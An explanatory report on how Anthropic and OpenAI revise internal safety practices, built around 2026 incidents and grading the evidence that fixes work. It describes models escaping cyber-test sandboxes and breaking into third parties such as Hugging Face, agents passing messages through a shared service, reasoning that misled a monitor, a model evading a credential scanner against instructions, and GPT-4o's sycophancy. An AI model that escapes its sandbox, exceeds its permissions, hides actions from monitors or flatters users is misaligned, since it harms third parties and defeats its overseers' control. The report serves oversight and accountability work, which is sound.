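# How AI developers revise their internal safety practices, and what outsiders can know about it

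## What internal safety practices are and who can see them change

Companies that develop advanced AI models apply safety procedures to their own work as well as to the products they sell. These internal safety practices include testing a new model for dangerous abilities, monitoring what it does on the company's own computers, restricting what it can access, and requiring approval before release. Companies revise these practices often, usually in small steps and after something has gone wrong. Outsiders can rarely watch a revision happen, so they depend on what the developer publishes and on the few officials and reviewers who see more.

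### One check, from fault to rule

One of the simplest of these practices is checking that a test environment has no connection to the internet. A developer tests how well a model can hack by putting it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and giving it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. If someone has left the sandbox connected to the internet, the model can end up attacking a real company.

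In 2026 this happened several times to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the company did not notice. It checked its test runs only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed in July that OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. All three began in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the access open. Nobody had properly checked the routes to the internet before the runs began, or was watching the logs in real time. A fourth incident, which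 the first search had missed, turned up in August while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and changed its safeguards. In its August 31, 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and built a classifier, an automated filter that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

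Anthropic then tried its monitors on the recorded incidents. In a later assessment, it reported that the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted the claim. Anthropic's August post included no measurements from the check on whether the environments were sealed, such as how many environments it had checked or how many open connections it had found.

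Anthropic also put the rule in writing, asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it follows too. By default, a cyber test has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the interface through which the model runs. Testers verify this before every evaluation. Before a run, they also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They phrase boundaries in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false, as happened at Irregular.

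Most revisions of a safety practice can roughly be described as finding a fault, changing the practice, trying the change, measuring the results and setting a rule, though not always in that order. For example, Anthropic restarted its tests and issued the new rule before it published any results from trying the monitors on the old incidents.

### The main practices and who decides on them

Sealing a sandbox is a change to isolation and security. So are Anthropic's decision to block all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and its cut in the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, the learned parameters that make up a model.

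Outsiders know more about testing. Developers use capability tests to estimate what a model could do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They use alignment tests to look for unintended conduct, such as deception or reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). Both have known limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later draw more out of it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release alignment tests gave no warning of behaviour as severe as that of the 2026 incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope, but it has since added one.

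Monitoring of internal use means watching what models do while the developer's own staff and automated systems run them. OpenAI does this in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes check the model's internal activity for patterns, then reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can go through the full transcript before the system alerts a person.

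Launch approval and incident response are more procedural. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and whom to notify. They then look for the root cause and work out whether the law requires a report. A retrospective, in which the company writes down what it has learned, is optional; OpenAI says it "may" conduct one if needed.

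OpenAI's central body for launches is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work, judges the remaining risk, and recommends anything from approval to further testing or stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

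Anthropic divides the work differently. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for how the company designs and carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the management and can appoint directors, has a growing role in review. According to Anthropic's (2023) log of the policy's versions, since April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These review powers do not allow the Trust to stop a launch.

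Whether a practice works depends in large part on what happens well below these bodies. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took precedence over research where necessary. Around the same time the company was using automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. An outsider could not have learned this from the policy and the names of the committees alone.

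### Why attention moved to the time before release

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators have largely tested models through external interfaces before deployment, and have seen little of the systems in which developers themselves run those models. This approach suits harm that comes from customers, but it misses internal use, which the paper defines as a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations.

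Internal use grew quickly. Anthropic says that by early April 2026 its staff were running autonomous agents at a scale its traditional access controls and monitoring were not built for. It was also producing training environments faster than its review systems could vet them.

A model inside the company may also run with fewer protections than the one on sale. Developers switch off the filters that block malicious hacking when they want to measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic judged that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in the three safety-test incidents it first reported. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company acknowledged the Hugging Face incident began in internal cyber evaluations for which it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

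Safeguards during development have become more important as models have become more capable. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" threshold, and also during development for models at its "Critical" threshold, whether or not it plans to release them. No model was subject to the second requirement in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. The first two stages come before any customer has access.

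"Internal" is a slightly misleading word here. In Anthropic's case, the open connection was in a contractor's environment, and the victims were third parties. The cases are alike in timing, because the harm came from work that needed no public release.

### The documents outsiders meet

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI also maintains a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Developers revise these policies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming, so the 2025 provisions on the Safety Advisory Group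 may change.

Developers publish a system card with a new model, reporting the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. They write risk reports periodically, and these are broader in scope. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports in February 2026 to quantify risk across all its deployed models. The reports present an argument about that risk, along with the evidence. The public may not see the full text. For example, that same month Anthropic published what it called the "external-facing version" of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

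A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. A developer can require an approved safety case internally before an activity starts. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now does this for every research job in which AI agents run.

A framework sets out what the developer has promised, and a system card describes what it found at one launch. A change in day-to-day practice between launches, such as a new monitoring rule, can easily appear in neither. The public learned of Anthropic's new sandbox rules, for example, from a blog post.

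### Who sees what

The public sees the documents above and whatever else the developer chooses to announce. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Regulators see somewhat more than the public. OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model its governance framework covers, and under the EU's code of practice, developers submit these reports to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. It also reports incidents that meet the legal criteria. It promises to publish any material change to the framework itself, with the reasons, within 30 days, so the public should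 learn of those changes not long after regulators do.

Reviewers under confidentiality see even more, though their terms vary widely. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers at Anthropic. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier, with access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and office space. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and legally privileged material.

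Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but they had worked under the older arrangement. They had only the company's internal risk report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a review of a report can test its reasoning but cannot establish that the monitors it describes are running.

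Employees are closest to the practices, and some of them will know when the daily routine no longer matches a written rule. Anthropic has a policy that lets employees report suspected breaches of its framework without retaliation. In early 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. These all go to people inside the company, so a concern may be resolved without any outsider learning of it.

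### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for a developer's claim that a revision has made its work safer can vary widely in strength. The ranking below is this report's own.

1. Announced: the developer states that it has made the change.
2. Measured by the developer: it has tested the effect and published a result.
3. Checked by an outsider: somebody independent has examined the changed practice itself.
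4. Confirmed in later use: the practice has worked on a real event that nobody staged.

OpenAI's system for halting research jobs is at the first grade. OpenAI says in *Control Room* that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has disclosed neither independent test results nor how often it has used the system to terminate a job.

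The same company's expanded monitoring has reached the second grade. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. Business Today reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI cautions that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. The developer also has an advantage in a replay because it knows which incident it is trying to catch.

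METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, have also assessed OpenAI's monitoring system, as it stood on and before July 21. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes. Claims about the same system therefore need separate grades, since outsiders have confirmed the flaws but the repairs are still at the first grade.

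An event in September is an example of the fourth grade. During a training run, an OpenAI model exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than a replay because nobody had arranged the event. But the account comes from OpenAI, so a claim can reach the fourth grade without passing the third. We also can't tell from one detection how many other escapes, if any, the monitors missed.

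## Finding out what needs to change

A developer can find a failing practice by comparing its conduct with its own policy, hearing from staff, searching old records for problems nobody noticed at the time, or through an incident or near miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their own failures to show how each of these works. The companies often found a fault in one of these ways after missing it in another.

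### Checking conduct against the policy

In October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also reviewed how well it had followed the old version during that policy's first year. Anthropic found four cases where it had not fully met the policy's exact requirements.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best possible performance, so that a test does not underestimate the model. The scaling buffer was a safety margin. Tests were meant to show that a model could grow about sixfold in scale without reaching a dangerous level of capability.

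| What Anthropic found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations 3 days after the 3-month interval had run out. | It clarified how to count the interval and extended it to 6 months. |
| It swapped the autonomy tests named in the policy for others without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do. | It removed the ambiguity and said it would clarify such points earlier in future. |
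| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. | It began tracking these gaps systematically. |
| In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the 6x scaling buffer. | It noted the problem in the new policy, since its methods could not yet give confident predictions of this kind. |

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the reasons: staff used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the substitute tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and the results were still well short of the thresholds. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because some of those results came from the evaluations that lacked basic elicitation. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate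 was low, and it had disclosed the limitation in an internal report.

Outsiders who reread the old policy could not settle whether the swapped tests breached it. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, they disagreed about what its wording required.

A review of this kind is good at finding late or missing paperwork, but it is less likely to find a safeguard that is off when everyone assumes it is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had introduced classifiers in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. This lapse began after the 2024 review, but a later review could easily have missed it if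 it checked that the classifiers existed but not which traffic passed through them.

### When a missed rule becomes a looser one

Three of Anthropic's four remedies changed the wording of the policy, and the fourth, tracking elicitation gaps, mainly changed the testing. Rewording a policy can be reasonable, since a first attempt will contain rules that turn out to be badly drafted or impossible to follow. But a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it may also just be changing the rule to match what it already does.

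The longer interval is the hardest of the four to judge. Regular testing exists so that a dangerous ability does not go unnoticed for long. Anthropic argued that a tight deadline leads to rushed elicitation, and a rushed test can miss such an ability. That is a legitimate argument about the rule's purpose, but Anthropic extended the deadline by three months after missing it by three days. Its account included no evidence that good elicitation needed six months rather than four, and no estimate of how far a model might advance in the extra time.

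One way to separate learning from drift is to ask whether the company could have justified the change if it had met its deadline. Anthropic might still have had a case for six months, but it would have needed to show how the quality of its tests depended on the time available, and it could have collected that evidence. It also helps to ask whether the company offered another protection in exchange, and whether it said what would lead it to tighten the rule again.

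Critics raised a broader version of this worry at the time. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, complained that the rewrite had made the company's red lines more implicit, and that employees would now design the evaluations as they went and send a report to the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to deploy. Another commenter replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified any evaluation either. That is a fair point about the old policy, but the chief executive still has the same incentive, so outsiders have reason to watch the direction of changes over several revisions. Anthropic concluded from its review that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance. If it keeps using that flexibility mainly after it has missed something, its policy will be drifting, even if the reason for each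 change sounds sensible.

### Reports from staff

Employees can notice things that a yearly review doesn't cover. In February 2026, Anthropic internally adopted the latest version of its policy for reporting suspected breaches, and it published that version on March 24. An employee will want to be fairly sure that somebody has broken a rule before filing a formal report, and the argument over the swapped tests shows how difficult that can be. The policy's new route for informal inquiries may help because employees can ask a question earlier, when they are less certain.

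AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed an earlier version of the policy. That version covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it handled violations of law and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. Anthropic had written the earlier version for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also appeared open to research partners and evaluation organisations. People could report anonymously through a commercial tool called NAVEX.

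The limited scope matters because a practice can be worrying without breaching the policy. An employee who thinks a contractor's sandbox looks badly sealed may not be able to name a clause it violates. A reporting channel also can't reveal faults that nobody has noticed. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew about the open internet connection in their tests, so nobody at either company could have reported it. Anthropic's March announcement also gave no figures for how often people had used the channel. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has few problems or its staff aren't reporting them.

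In other cases staff see the problem, but the people who could act on it never hear about it. This happened at OpenAI in the two months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the test with its hacking filters off, in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The sandboxes could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had treated the sandboxes as isolated, although their isolation depended on that service being secure.

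The company also had little insight into the agents' reasoning. It had monitored its models' written reasoning for some time, but mostly when staff used models for coding, and much less in research workloads such as training runs and evaluations.

People at OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the shared service and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

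Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use brought the service down. The outage triggered another alert, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the vulnerabilities it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By July 8 agents were on the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

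OpenAI says that when it made the July repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. But a team had seen the messages in May, and responders saw them again in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

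Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on July 19, but the alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had.

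OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems and almost eight weeks after its own staff had seen agents on the internet. It might well have taken longer if other agents had not set off an alert at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the account of the May and June warnings rests largely on OpenAI's word.

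Incidents usually get attention in proportion to the damage they do, and until July the agents at OpenAI had done little visible damage. Some organisations deliberately treat such incidents as near misses, as METR (2026) did with two minor attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it still increased its investment in security. The on-call staff at OpenAI could have treated the June alert the same way, because the agents had already reached somewhere the sandbox should have kept them out of, whether or not they had damaged anything.

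### Searching old records

Anthropic began its look-back review of past records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and found its first three break-ins within a day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs, and four of those six hit the same organisation. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

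The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic says its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss something this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, and a random tenth of the runs would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of the six. Even if the sample had included one, a reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

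This first search missed the fourth incident. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose which ones to read by finding the runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The agent overlooked a set of these runs, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9.

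Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly good evidence that those records contain no other break-in of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, because the first scan would have missed anything that left no trace of the internet. The second scan used a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models, and Anthropic had already found that one of them could write reasoning that misled a monitor. The search did find the four known cases again, which is some reassurance, but four is too few to estimate how many it missed. In a separate check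 of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found less serious cases, in which models had used several sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside.

The question that prompts a look-back also limits what it can find. Anthropic was looking for cases like OpenAI's, in which models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic more broadly how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. In a letter of September 2 he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed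 this question. Anthropic published the results of a larger search a week later, but they did not include that count either.

METR has done an initial scan of its own evaluations and says it currently has no evidence that any agent hacked a third party.

### Root causes and nearest faults

After an incident, there is usually a fault that the developer can fix at once and without which the incident would not have happened. A root cause is harder to find, because it is whatever would lead to another incident in a different way, even after that fault is fixed.

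In early July, OpenAI staff removed the agents' shared login to the package service and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had used it to reach the internet by another route. The sandboxes still depended on a shared service, and the agents still had reasons to look for a way around their restrictions.

One of those reasons was the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the agents' earlier attempts to get around restrictions, which made further attempts more likely.

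OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This is hard to reconcile with its own timeline. On May 8, an agent in a training run had already tried to get around its restrictions when it could not finish an impossible spreadsheet task, and other agents were leaving messages within days. The security news site CyberScoop reports OpenAI's broader conclusion that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That conclusion fits the earlier episodes better because it explains them without a coincidence.

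Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access and Claude had apparently believed this. By September, the company thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they had no access, despite considerable evidence that they did. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

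The researchers got part of the new evidence by rerunning the models from partway through the original transcripts and changing the information they saw. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The two models had therefore gone wrong for different reasons, and closing the open connection that both had would not correct either problem.

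The search for a cause in training has been less conclusive. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the production models misbehaved less. This supports Anthropic's view that defects in training can produce such behaviour. But in its actual training runs, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause.

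Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and it is probably right. A developer should fix the most direct cause immediately, and can do so before it understands the others. It needs a fuller explanation before deciding to resume the work, including why nobody noticed the problem sooner. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7 with a repaired service, when the people in charge of incident response did not yet know what the agents had been using the service for.

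## Trying a change before relying on it

OpenAI's July repair of its package service lasted less than two days. It is hard to tell from a change's design whether it will work, so a developer has to try it, preferably where a failure will do little harm and the old arrangement is still available.

### The steps of a trial

Suppose a monitor has missed several cases in which agents left their sandbox, and engineers have built a replacement. A careful trial would go roughly like this:

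1. The team writes down the fault and the effect it expects. "The new monitor will be better" is too vague to turn out false. "It will flag at least eight of our ten recorded escapes and interrupt fewer than one ordinary session in 500" could easily turn out false.
2. It changes one thing. If the team also tightens the sandbox that week and the escapes stop, it won't know which change stopped them.
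3. It tries the change on past cases, by running the new monitor over the records of the ten escapes and a sample of ordinary sessions.
4. It tries the change on a small share of live work, such as one research group's agents. Old records can't show how people and models will respond to the new monitor.
5. Before the live trial starts, it decides what result would make it reverse the change and who can give the order. People who have spent weeks building something can usually find an excuse for a bad result once they have seen it.
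6. It extends the change in stages and checks the results at each one.

When a company tries a new safety practice live, it usually makes sense to keep the old protection on. Running both an old and a new monitor, for example, costs more for a while, but if the new one is flawed, the company is no worse protected than before.

Developers often release models in stages too. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses. A phased release is a trial only if the company would hold back the next phase after a bad result, and outsiders rarely know beforehand what result would lead it to do so.

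### Plan, do, study, act

Most of this procedure comes from the plan-do-study-act cycle, which grew out of Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming's work on quality in industry. A team plans a change, tries it on a small scale, studies the results, and then adopts the change, abandons it or repeats the cycle. Hospitals have used versions of the cycle since the 1990s, often testing a change with one patient, then three, then five. AI developers can add a step by rerunning recorded events, which a hospital ward can't do.

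Published hospital projects have rarely followed the method in full. Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method*, examined 73 articles that described using it. Only 14 documented a series of cycles in which each cycle drew on lessons from the one before. Of the 47 articles with enough detail for a full comparison, 4 predicted the change's effect, and 7 used data collected at least monthly to guide the next step.

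Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues (2019) report in *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* that two of those 73 projects had followed the recommended method. They also reviewed 120 newer projects, published in 2015 and 2016, of which 118 reported an improvement. Only 50 had set a numerical target, and 18 of those missed it but still reported a positive change. Of the 72 projects with adequate records, 3 had all four features the reviewers looked for: linked cycles, regular data, small-scale testing and a stated reason to expect an improvement. Only 10 of the 72 tested the change on a small scale. The other 62 tried it on a whole department or put it fully into practice.

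An article can leave out steps that a team took, so some of these projects were probably more careful than they look. *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) gave a closer view of daily practice because it examined 421 cycles that 39 teams in north-west London had logged as they worked. Seven cycles met all six of the study's standards. Of the 294 fully recorded cycles that tested a change or gathered information, 36 included a prediction. That share rose from zero in the first round of projects to 17.5% in the third, after the programme gave teams more hands-on help and spread their training over the life of a project.

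We can't tell from these studies whether the full method works better than a partial one, because so few projects used all of it. But it is easy to report an improvement without first setting a target that the change could miss. An AI developer's claim that a new safeguard has helped is more credible if the company said beforehand how much it should help.

Reed and Card (2015), in *The problem with Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles*, blame the poor record partly on the belief that the method is easy. Teams plan too little, continue trials that are plainly failing, or move too quickly from small tests to full use. They also choose weak remedies, such as training and written policies, without considering stronger ones. An evaluation of a UK hospital safety programme had called some problems "too big and hairy" for the method. Reed and Card disagree, but they think large problems need much more expertise,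 money and senior management support than teams usually get.

### GPT-4o and a trial that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

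OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old version, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the good test results, and it decided to launch the update.

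The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the candidate changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the reward signal that limited sycophancy. Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, so a developer has to test the combined version as a new change. OpenAI did test the combined version, but none of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems.

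The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. One of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted such ratings too. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well on a test that measures user approval. A longer or larger test of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

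OpenAI then changed its launch rules. The safety evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of small updates.

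The new rule addresses the decision that OpenAI got wrong, but it doesn't specify how strong the testers' doubts must be or who settles a disagreement. The next team with a popular model and a few uneasy testers will face much the same choice. A record of launches OpenAI delayed because of testers' doubts would be better evidence that the rule works.

### Turning past failures into tests

OpenAI ran its next trial more carefully. In the spring of 2026 it gave some staff access to a new model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it was also unusually persistent about getting around restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, while the task's instructions were to submit them to a public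 code repository. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted the results to the repository. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case the model got around a scanner that had blocked its use of a login credential.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not picked up this behaviour, so it paused access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

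OpenAI then reran the model with the new safeguards on, in a small set of the internal environments where it had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that the actions they missed were all low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and on July 20 it said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI didn't publish how many environments it replayed or how many actions the safeguards caught and missed. It acknowledges in a footnote that the model may act differently each time, partly by chance and partly because OpenAI can't reconstruct the old environment perfectly. So if nothing goes wrong in a rerun, the safeguards may have worked or the model may not have tried anything. Running a monitor on old records, as OpenAI later did with the Hugging Face incident, avoids this problem because the records already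 contain the bad actions, but it can't show how the model would respond to being stopped. A developer would do well to use both methods, and to repeat each rerun with the safeguards off for comparison.

The severity ratings also deserve some scepticism. One miss that OpenAI judged minor was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried for no good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. If a developer rates a failure by the damage it did, a dangerous action that happened to fail will look minor.

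OpenAI changed several safeguards at once, so its replay tested them together. That was reasonable when the aim was to restore access safely, but it leaves the company less sure which safeguards it can relax. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. Each round of tuning is a new change and should go through the same tests.

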